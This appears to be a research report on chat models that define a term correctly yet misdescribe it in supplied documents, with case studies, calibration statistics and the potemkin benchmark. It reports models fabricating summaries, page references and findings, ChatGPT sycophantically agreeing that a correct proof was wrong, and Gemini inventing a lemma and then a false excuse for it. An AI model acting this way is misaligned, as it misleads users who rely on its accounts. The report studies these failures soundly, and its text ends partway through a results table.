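# When a chat model defines a term correctly but misdescribes it in a document

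## The two answers and how they can disagree

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to written requests. People use them to explain technical terms and to summarise, classify or answer questions about documents. A model may define a term accurately in one chat and then, just as confidently, misstate what the term means in a document it has been given, or what the whole document is about.

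Suppose a biologist gives a chat model a paper on sequence alignment, the technique of writing DNA or protein sequences one above the other so that corresponding positions line up. The model replies that the paper proposes a method for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The biologist then opens a new chat and asks what sequence alignment is, and the model defines it correctly. Not knowing the term therefore doesn't explain the bad summary.

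A definition question is a request to define or explain a term, with no document supplied. A misdescription is a wrong statement about what a supplied document says, what a term in it means, or what field it belongs to. The model's answer to a definition question and its description of a document can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | Describes the document correctly | Misdescribes the document |
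|---|---|---|
| Defines the term correctly | Both answers are right | The biologist's case |
| Defines the term wrongly | The model gets by on what the document itself explains | The model lacks the knowledge, and both answers show it |

This report is about the upper right cell, where the model defines a term correctly but misdescribes it in a document. This case is awkward in practice because a careful user who first tested the model by asking for a definition would have passed it. The lower left cell, a wrong definition with a correct description, is less odd than it looks, because many papers explain their terms in the opening paragraphs and a summary can draw on those explanations. The lower right cell is what one would expect from an ordinary test of knowledge.

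We need both answers to place a failure in the table. A study that collects bad summaries but no definitions can't show which of the two right-hand cells a failure belongs in. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) covers both answers, though it uses short examples instead of documents. Its "potemkin rate" measures how often a model misuses a concept it has defined correctly.

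### Where each answer comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, about three-quarters of an English word on average by the University of New Mexico's reckoning. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next. The probability of a whole answer is a product of these steps:

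p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Every factor in that product depends on two stores of information. One is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. They hold whatever the model learned about biology. The other is the context window, which Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines as all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. The guide likens it to a "working memory". The window holds the operator's standing instructions, any saved memories, the conversation so far, attached documents and the user's latest message. Researchers call what the weights hold parametric knowledge and what the window holds contextual knowledge, as in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric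 and Contextual Knowledge* (2026).

When the biologist asks for a definition of sequence alignment in an empty chat, the context window contains little beyond the question, so the substance of the answer has to come from the model's weights. When the biologist asks for a summary, the window also contains thousands of tokens of the paper, and both the weights and the paper's text influence every word of the reply.

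The model doesn't look up the definition it would have given when it writes the summary. That definition exists as text only after the model has written it, and nobody had asked for it in the first chat. However, many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning includes a definition, the definition enters the context window and can influence the rest. A slip can also influence what follows, because once the model has written "AI safety" in the first sentence of a summary, every later token depends partly on those words.

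The model produces a right definition and a wrong summary using the same weights on different inputs, and nothing forces the two to agree. It is harder to say why the summary goes wrong when the paper is in the context window, and this mechanism doesn't explain it.

### Four kinds of error

Researchers often call any false or unsupported output a hallucination. The word covers several failures, each judged by a different standard. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) sorts them as follows; the examples in the last column are invented.

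| Kind | Standard for judging the answer | Evidence in the supplied text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality error | Facts about the world | Not required | With no document in the chat, the model defines sequence alignment as a way of making AI safe |
| Faithfulness error | The supplied text | Present | The model has the whole biology paper and summarises it as a paper on AI alignment |
| Knowledge conflict | The supplied text set against what the model learned | Present, and contrary to what the model learned | The paper corrects a figure from older textbooks, and the model repeats the old figure |
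| Missing local definition | The full source document | Absent | Page 2 restricts "alignment" to proteins; the model receives only page 9 and counts DNA alignments as well |

The distinction between factuality and faithfulness is the most widely used of these, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses it to classify hallucinations in text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple case: an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary says the regulator rejected it. The two standards can also disagree. If an article got a date wrong and the summary corrected it without comment, the summary would be true but unfaithful.

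The biologist's summary might get the paper's subject wrong without contradicting any single sentence in it, so a test for contradiction alone is too narrow. *HAD* (2025), which classifies hallucinations for detection software, includes output that misinterprets the supplied text as well as output that contradicts it. By that classification, the summary is a faithfulness error. It can also be a factuality error if it goes on to explain sequence alignment as a safety technique.

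Strictly, a knowledge conflict is a situation in which a supplied text disagrees with what the model learned in training, and the question is which source the model follows. It commits a faithfulness error if it follows its training against the text, and it passes on a falsehood if it follows a mistaken text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) separates this conflict from contradictions among several supplied texts and from contradictions within what the model learned, which show up as different answers when a question is reworded.

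In the biologist's case, the paper and the model's learned definition agree about sequence alignment, and the summary contradicts both, so this is not a straightforward conflict between text and training. Such a conflict would arise if the paper gave "alignment" a local meaning, which is the sense or scope that one document or community gives to a term, as opposed to the usual meaning a model has learned from general text.

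A missing local definition differs from the others because the model may have correctly read everything it received. Wu and Xiao's cases include a contract that limits "Trademarks" to a list in an exhibit. A model that sees only a later clause has no indication of the limit, so its answer fits the clause but is wrong under the contract. This looks the same as a misreading, and a user who has uploaded the whole document will assume it is one.

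### Confident tone, stated confidence and warning signals

When people say a model misdescribes a document "confidently", they usually mean that it writes without hedges, which is a matter of style. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" with a consistent meaning. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they estimated the model's underlying confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. Within one kind of task, a given phrase corresponded to a fairly steady level of confidence. Across tasks, that level drifted, and different phrases corresponded to similar levels. The lack of a hedge is therefore poor evidence that a summary is right, and a model's hedges are less informative than a careful colleague's.

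A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its own answer is right, and researchers get it by asking the model. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times, requesting a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. Five of the models scored worse than a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25 per cent confidence.

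Models are usually overconfident, but not on every kind of question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88 per cent but answered 79 per cent of questions correctly. They were most overconfident on hard material. On questions about a reading passage, the part of the test closest to work with documents, the models did well and all but the smallest were underconfident. Those passages came from a school examination, so the result may not apply to a technical paper.

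To help a user decide which summary to distrust, a model's stated confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Even perfect calibration does not guarantee this. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a warning signal, such as low stated confidence, ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer ranks as more suspect than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

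Suppose two models each answer ten questions about documents and each gets eight right.

| | Confidence on the eight right answers | Confidence on the two wrong answers | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% on all | 80% on both | 80% | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% on six, 70% on two | 90% and 60% | 86% | 0.875 |

Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. Model A ties on all of them, and each tie counts as half, so it scores 8 out of 16, or 0.5. Model B's wrong answer at 60 per cent is below all eight right answers, which gives 8 pairs. Its wrong answer at 90 per cent is below only the six right answers at 95, which gives 6 more, for a score of 14 out of 16, or 0.875. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the errors. Model B overstates its accuracy, but a user who rechecked its least confident answers would soon find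 one of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constant confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, so they report AUROC alongside calibration.

Real models can come close to Model A. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three small open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5 per cent of stated confidences were below one half. Confidences clustered near the top of the scale even when the answer was wrong. The stated number is itself generated text, and in their set-up the model writes it after the answer and conditions it on that answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) located a signal inside models that tracks whether an answer is correct, and found it almost unrelated to the signal behind the stated number. A model may therefore contain usable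 information about its own errors that the reader never sees.

Readers can't reliably catch these errors themselves. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments in which 301 participants judged from a model's explanation whether its answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for the participants. Longer explanations raised participants' trust but did not improve their judgement. The models are old now, but the participants mostly lacked expertise in the questions, which puts them in much the same position as someone who asks for a summary of a paper they haven't read.

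### What a clean demonstration needs

A screenshot of a good definition beside a bad summary is suggestive but leaves several mundane explanations open. Ruling them out takes four precautions.

Both answers must come from the same model at the same settings. If a strong model gives the definition and a weaker one writes the summary, a disagreement shows only that the two models differ. This is easy to get wrong in a consumer app. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the available models and reasoning levels depend on the user's plan, and ChatGPT may switch to another model once the user reaches a limit.

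There must also be proof that the text reached the model, because a successful upload does not guarantee it. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a system that put the first 110,000 tokens of a long document into the context window and the rest into a search index. The model received only those parts of the rest that a search returned. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* says that images inside project files may not be included automatically. Pasting the relevant pages into the message is safer. Asking the model to quote the passage behind its answer is a useful check, but an exact quotation proves only that the quoted passage reached the model. If the missing part contained a definition, the failure belongs under missing local definitions.

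The definition question needs a new chat. Earlier turns stay in the context window, so a model that has just summarised the paper can take its definition from the paper, and its answer is then weak evidence of what is stored in its weights. Asking for the definition first in the same chat does not help, because the definition may influence the summary and hide the failure. Even a new chat may draw on past conversations if a ChatGPT setting allows it. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" option that switches off memory, custom instructions and plugins if the user selects it before the first message.

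The last requirement is to repeat the request, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness and can give different answers each time. If a model misdescribes one paper in twenty by accident, someone who tries twenty papers has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating the summary request separates such accidents from a stable error, a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Wu and Xiao drew ten further answers to each question, and about 40 per cent of one model's errors were identical in all ten.

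Definitions need the same treatment, since one good definition can also be luck. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of conflicts between text and training, counted a model as knowing something only if it gave the same answer to every wording of the question and rejected the alternatives. Even with all these checks, a person who knows the document still has to recognise that the description is wrong.

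## Summaries checked by people who knew the document

A complete record of this failure would show the same model defining a term correctly in an empty chat and misdescribing a supplied document that uses the term. Researchers' blogs and forums contain many complaints about bad summaries, but a search of them found none that showed both. People who catch a bad summary of their own work tend to post the summary and explain what the work was really about, and they have no particular reason to ask for a definition in a new chat.

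The closest recorded case is a comment in a thread on the LessWrong forum, *Has anyone had the experience of trying to explain their idea*. The commenter wanted to make intermediate values more visible in the logit lens, a technique that reads a language model's internal states partway through its computation as if they were predictions of the next token. Claude kept recommending the tuned lens, which by the commenter's account makes the next token clearer and erases everything else, the opposite of what the commenter wanted. Claude suggested it again even after explaining why it made no sense for this purpose.

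Claude therefore explained a concept correctly but failed to apply it. However, no document was involved, and both the explanation and the bad advice came from an ongoing conversation with no transcript. The cases that do involve documents lack the definition, so they can show at most that a model misdescribed a text, and the strength of that evidence varies a good deal.

### A familiar subject and an unfamiliar text

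Gerben Wierda, a Dutch IT architect, summarised a 50-page paper himself, then asked ChatGPT to do the same, and published the comparison in May 2024. The paper, *De governance van pensioenfondsen vanaf de stelselwijziging* by Maatman, Melis and colleagues (2024), is about how Dutch pension funds should be governed after the country's change of pension system. ChatGPT's summary read well, but Wierda judged that it missed the substance of the paper's proposals. He thought ChatGPT had shortened the text without summarising it, and that what the model had learned about the subject in training had outweighed the paper itself.

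The dates make this plausible. The paper came out in January 2024, probably too late for the training data of a model in use that May, but the Dutch had been arguing about pension reform for years, so the training data would have covered the debate. Wierda's comparison can't rule out the possibility that ChatGPT didn't receive or didn't use all 50 pages. People may also disagree somewhat about what a summary of a long policy paper should keep.

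Bednar (2025), in *GenAI summaries of articles*, provides better evidence that learned associations can enter a summary, because he pasted the text in. Bednar, an information systems researcher at the University of Portsmouth, had GPT summarise seven articles, most of them about cybersecurity and connected devices in healthcare. He supplied each article both as a link and as copied text, and typically asked for 200 words on the arguments and conclusions related to cybersecurity. He then searched the article for the basis of each statement in the summary, and went back to the source more than three times before recording an error.

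He lists 26 errors from the articles. One summary credited a 2017 review of threats to healthcare cybersecurity with points about phishing, European data protection law and the training of AI systems, but Bednar says the review mentions none of them. According to another summary, its article warned that new devices may be incompatible with outdated systems, which the article doesn't discuss. One would expect to find all of these points in *some* article on healthcare cybersecurity, which fits Wierda's explanation.

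In Bednar's examples, however, the model may have attributed a point from one paper to another. One of the sentences he quotes refers to "both authors", which suggests that the model was writing about several papers together. He also gives no error rate and doesn't name the model version. Because he set out to collect serious errors, readers can't use his list to estimate how often they occur.

One item on the list may be a case of a summary that is true but unfaithful. GPT wrote that an article by Tully and colleagues described the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Bednar counts this as an error because the article refers to an attack in 2016, but WannaCry did happen in May 2017. The model either corrected a wrong date without saying so or replaced a lesser-known attack with a famous one, and a reader would need to check the article to find out which.

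Document length is probably less of a problem for current models than it was in Wierda's case. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* reports that newer models have largely overcome the "lost in the middle" problem, in which a model overlooks material halfway through a long input. Performance still fell sharply once the input passed 5,000 social media posts, or about 70,000 tokens, and accuracy was down to 50 to 53 per cent at 20,000 posts. A 50-page paper probably has fewer than 50,000 tokens. Processing thousands of separate posts is different from summarising one argument, so the study is weak evidence about whether a current model would pick out the right proposals, but it does suggest that the model is less likely to miss them because of the paper's length.

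### Texts that never reached the model

In 2024, Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the web address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. GPT-4o made one up. Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that this happened because a file specifying which pages automated visitors may fetch from The Verge's website barred ChatGPT's browsing tool from the whole site.

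The model therefore had little more than the address. It should have replied that it couldn't open the page, and inventing a summary was a serious fault, but it can't have misread an article it never received. Patel's case is a factuality error and doesn't show whether a model can define a term and then misread it.

Bednar produced the same failure deliberately. He asked GPT about three books by Peter Checkland and co-authors without supplying them, and it answered with page references, including page 115 of a 2006 book for a discussion of AI that isn't there. GPT also gave false page references when it had the text. Bednar had it summarise an electronic copy of a 1983 book by Enid Mumford chapter by chapter, and it cited pages 118 and 140 of an edition with 108 pages. It also cited page 88 of Bednar's own book for remarks on the biases of AI, but that page explains a planning tool called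 the variance matrix.

The case that Illingworth (2026) describes in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* is harder to classify. In April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack, and the summary stated that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. They then analysed the poems to learn what participants knew and thought about environmental change. The study was qualitative and didn't look at memory, and the 27 per cent figure appears nowhere in it.

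Illingworth doesn't say whether he gave Claude the paper or only its title. If he attached the paper, Claude made a drastic faithfulness error, getting both the subject and the type of study wrong. If he gave only the title, the case is like Patel's. The summary also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018. This is weak evidence that Claude didn't have the text, since a journal article normally has its year on the first page.

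Illingworth's post includes neither an explanation of qualitative studies from Claude in a new chat nor proof that the paper was in the context window. With both, he would have had something close to the full pattern. The explanation would have been easy to get, since Claude could very probably have said what a qualitative study is, and that such a study doesn't normally yield a percentage effect.

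A model may also misdescribe a document because it received only part of it, even if it describes that part fairly. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave full articles to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, and had it judge how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Except in the social sciences and humanities, the discussion tended to state the result more cautiously than the abstract or conclusion. A model that can reach only the abstract, perhaps because the article is behind a paywall, could therefore summarise the abstract accurately and still overstate the article's main result. The measurement relies on a model's ability to judge how strong a claim is, which later work gives some reason to doubt.

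### A question that assumed there was a mistake

In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened* (2026), the set theorist Asaf Karagila describes sending the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 a link to a paper he had written with Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut. He asked where the mistake was in the paper's "incorrect proof" of a theorem. The proof was correct as far as anyone knew, and a journal had accepted the paper.

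ChatGPT reported mistakes anyway, and misdescribed the proof in doing so. The theorem is about two types of very large infinite number, inaccessible and measurable cardinals, and assumes that the smallest inaccessible cardinal is also the smallest measurable one. ChatGPT said the proof carried this coincidence over into the core model, a smaller and better-behaved universe of sets inside the full one. The proof doesn't do this, and couldn't, because the core model obeys the axiom of choice, under which every measurable cardinal has inaccessible cardinals below it. When Karagila objected, ChatGPT agreed with him and said the mistake was elsewhere.

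This case fits the pattern poorly because Karagila told the model in his question that the proof was wrong. He attributes much of the trouble to chat models' eagerness to please. On another day he opened a temporary chat and asked for an analysis without suggesting a mistake. ChatGPT then did what he calls an "okayish job" and found that the proof seemed to hold up. He tried each wording only once, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the leading question caused much of the error.

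ChatGPT also explained the concept itself incorrectly. The Mitchell order ranks the measures on a measurable cardinal κ, and o(κ) is the height of that ranking. Suppose a normal measure on κ concentrates on the smaller cardinals λ with o(λ) ≥ α. It follows almost directly from the definition that o(κ) > α, but ChatGPT told Karagila that this condition wasn't enough to guarantee it. The model's trouble with the paper may have come partly from a lack of knowledge, or the leading question may have distorted its explanation of the concept as well.

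Karagila also tried Google's Gemini. Its "thinking" mode described the paper's content correctly and called the proof probably correct. Its "Pro" mode reported a flaw in Lemma 3.2. The paper has no Lemma 3.2, and when Karagila pointed this out, Gemini replied that a revision had removed it.

### What an expert reader adds

All of these reports depend on someone who knew the document, and authors catch errors that other readers would miss. *AI summary 'trashed author's work' and took weeks to be corrected* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes the case of Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student who had published her first lead-author article in an Elsevier journal. The publisher added AI-generated questions and answers that misrepresented her findings, and the correction took weeks.

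However, authors are not neutral judges of summaries of their own work. A post by WS-DL (2026), a web and digital libraries research group, argues that authors who know a summary is AI-generated will object to its phrasing and structure even when they can find no substantive error. It compares AI summaries to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a figure that is almost but not quite human.

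Authors also know things that never made it onto the page. In *ChatGPT error or human error*, Reiter (2023) describes a medical note that used "CNP" for a doctor's initials without explaining it. The abbreviation confused both ChatGPT and other doctors, and the doctor who wrote the note agreed that it should have been clearer. If that doctor had been the only judge, the confusion would have been recorded as the model's mistake. A reader who knows the field but didn't write the document is a useful check on the author's verdict.

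Writers in the press office of *Science*, the journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), summarise new research papers for journalists every week. In December 2023, according to CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, the office began testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write to its house style. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, describes the method in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025). For about a year, she had ChatGPT summarise papers the team had already covered, using three prompts for each. One asked for a general account, another asked for a more technical one that journalists could still follow, and the third followed the office's template. The writer who had covered the paper then rated the summaries.

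Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* reports that ChatGPT's summaries averaged 2.26 out of 5 for whether they could pass among the team's own, and 2.14 for whether they were compelling. The writers gave a single 5 and thirty 1s. They knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, in a trial of a tool that might have replaced them. Eisenstadt defends using them as raters, arguing that only someone who has read the paper will notice that a summary leaves out the sample size or that the subjects were mice. That is fair, but the scores still mix accuracy with style, so a correct summary could score low for being dull.

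Eisenstadt's examples are more informative than the averages. A paper in *Science Advances* had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia, but the correlation disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." Eisenstadt says ChatGPT made mistakes about correlation and causation several times. It could very likely have explained the difference if asked, though the writers don't report asking. Of all the errors in these tests, this one comes closest to a correct definition paired with a wrong description.

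For another paper, a writer wondered whether ChatGPT had analysed the right study. That sounds like the case of the biologist whose sequence alignment paper was described as a paper on AI safety, but Eisenstadt treated the writer's case as an outlier and gave no details. She was impressed with how ChatGPT handled review and perspective articles, in which a human author has already interpreted the research. When asked to cover two studies in one summary, it covered only one.

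The models in the test date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't describe current ones. Eisenstadt has no plan to repeat it.

### Counting overstatements by rule

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, relied less on readers' impressions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. They then looked for three features in the stated results of each original and each summary:

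- a generic claim, which drops the quantity and speaks of a whole category ("parental warmth is protective");
- a result in the present tense, where the original reported in the past tense what had happened in one sample;
- a recommendation to act.

A text with any of these counted as generalised. Across all the models, the odds that a summary was generalised were twice the odds for the original abstracts. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, and they can make differences look enormous. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the odds were 39 times as high as for the originals. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised, compared with 89 of LLaMA's 100 summaries of them. That gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25, for the abstracts and 89/11, or about 8.1, for the summaries, a ratio of about 32. The figure of 39 comes from a statistical model that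 also allows for the prompt and other settings.

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. The simple prompt only requested a summary. The systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. For the 100 medical abstracts, the table gives the percentage of summaries that were generalised; 20 per cent of the abstracts themselves were generalised.

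| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised summaries more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study it nearly doubled the odds of one, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Among the other companies' models, the newer ones mostly did worse than the older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76 per cent. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

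The comparison with human writers used full medical articles that experts had already summarized for a journal digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a summary containing broad generalizations were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. These experts were writing for other doctors, and as Peters and Chin-Yee point out, a university press office might have done worse.

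When the researchers reran some of the models on the same texts, the overall rate of generalised summaries didn't change significantly. The tendency to generalise was therefore steady, but this doesn't show that a model overstated the same papers each time.

The errors counted under the rule range from harmless to serious. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain type. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which counted as an error because of the change of tense. Another abstract reported that two specified weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, whether or not they were also receiving certain other treatments. It added that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA called dulaglutide "an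 effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, which could mislead a doctor.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, saying that general claims are sometimes justified and often useful to the public. They assessed only whether the summaries were faithful to the text supplied, not whether the broader claims were true. Utrecht University's press release for the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases, which is a broader claim than what Peters and Chin-Yee found.

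Overgeneralising is also a milder failure than the biologist's. LLaMA correctly identified the abstract's subject as dulaglutide and diabetes but got the scope of the finding wrong. Nobody asked it a suitable definition question, such as what a 26-week trial against a placebo can establish about a drug's safety.

*Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up with newer models including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, offers a possible reason for the habit. The models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generic wording for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked it. If models don't flag sweeping claims as a problem, asking one to check its own summary for overstatement may not help much.

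More recent work has focused on the error that alarmed Eisenstadt. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) describes an analysis of 194,631 articles on cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one point in time and so can rarely establish what caused what. On average, 46 per cent of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual share rose from 20 per cent in 2000 to 60 per cent. Experiments with five models, using 100 articles each, found that their summaries can remove hedges and add causal claims where the article reported only an association. Much of the overclaiming was already in the articles, and a model that repeats it has summarised them faithfully, so only the causal claims a model adds are its own errors.

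Illingworth has noticed the same change in the errors. He no longer gets invented references, but summaries still report a correlation as a cause or present a study's stated limitation as a key finding. He cites another 2026 study, of six models and 100 peer-reviewed articles, in which adding guardrails to the prompt could reduce causal overclaiming. That is more encouraging than the result Peters and Chin-Yee got when they simply asked for accuracy, although the two studies measured different errors.

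## A benchmark of defining against using a concept

Unlike the people who caught bad summaries, Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to define the concept. They kept the cases where the definition was correct, then measured how well the same model used the concept. They took the word "potemkin" from Potemkin villages, facades that gave the illusion of something solid behind them.

### Why one good answer can be enough for people

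Mancoridis and colleagues begin their argument with how we test people's understanding. Someone who understands what a haiku is should be able to tell whether any poem is one. No examiner can check this for every poem, but a few questions usually satisfy us. The paper argues that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

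Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0,1} that maps a string to 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and to 0 otherwise. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, which contains f* and the human misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on every string in S must be f*.

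An invented example with three strings shows how this works.

| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A person who thinks any three lines will do | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A chat model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the first three rows are all the interpretations people hold, the definition is a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation accepts it. The 5-7-5 poem isn't a keystone by itself, because someone who thinks any three lines qualify also accepts it. The chat model accepts the correct definition but also accepts a 5-8-5 poem. It has potemkin understanding, which Mancoridis and colleagues define as agreeing with f* on every string in a keystone set while differing from f* somewhere else. The 5-8-5 poem is a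 potemkin, which is a string on which the model and f* differ.

The step from "passed the keystone" to "understands the concept" relies entirely on F_h. The keystone rules out the wrong interpretations that humans hold, but it can miss ones that no human holds. If F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have, the examination is valid for models when F_l = F_h. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that no model has a wrong interpretation that agrees with f* on the keystone. But the only way to find out is to test models on other strings, which the keystone was supposed to make unnecessary.

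The framework gives no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone. The benchmark assumes that a correct definition is one, although people can also recite definitions they cannot use. The framework also relies on functions, which give one answer per string, while a chat model may answer the same question differently on a second try.

### What the models had to do

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined every concept: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. A correct definition of the Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give the full rhyme scheme and say that the whole poem is in iambic pentameter.

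Three tests of use followed. In the classification test, a model had to say whether an example was a true instance of a concept. Each concept in literary techniques and game theory had ten examples, half of them true. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Doctoral students in economics wrote the games. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and paid psychologists to judge whether the writer of each post showed each of two named biases.

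The generation test required a new example that met extra conditions. Each literary prompt set a theme, a rule of form and a required word. For instance, a model might have to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse). For the biases, the example had to show two and avoid a third.

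In the editing test, the model changed or completed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. It might fill a gap in a haiku, alter a game, or add a line of dialogue to a Reddit post.

Mancoridis and colleagues report 3,159 labelled items in the dataset. Their counts for the separate tests are 2,030 for classifying, 224 for generating and 791 for editing, which add up to 3,045, or 3,269 with the definitions. They don't explain the small discrepancy.

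Mancoridis and colleagues open the paper with an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem whose lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost", and asked it to fill the blank so that the poem was ABAB. The missing word had to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o supplied "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", the model answered that it doesn't.

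Mancoridis and colleagues call this combination of answers irreconcilable with anything a human would give. That seems a little strong, because "soft" sounds like the words at the end of the neighbouring lines and a hurried person might write it too. Another of their examples is harder to excuse. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but when they asked it for a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, its answer was wrong. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct. Neither ABAB rhyme nor the triangle rule is among the 32 concepts, so these two cases illustrate the failure but don't count toward the measured rates.

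### The rates and the doubled column

The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2 per cent). They did much worse when they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying: potemkin rate | Classifying: wrong answers (%) | Generating: wrong answers (%) | Editing: wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
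| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
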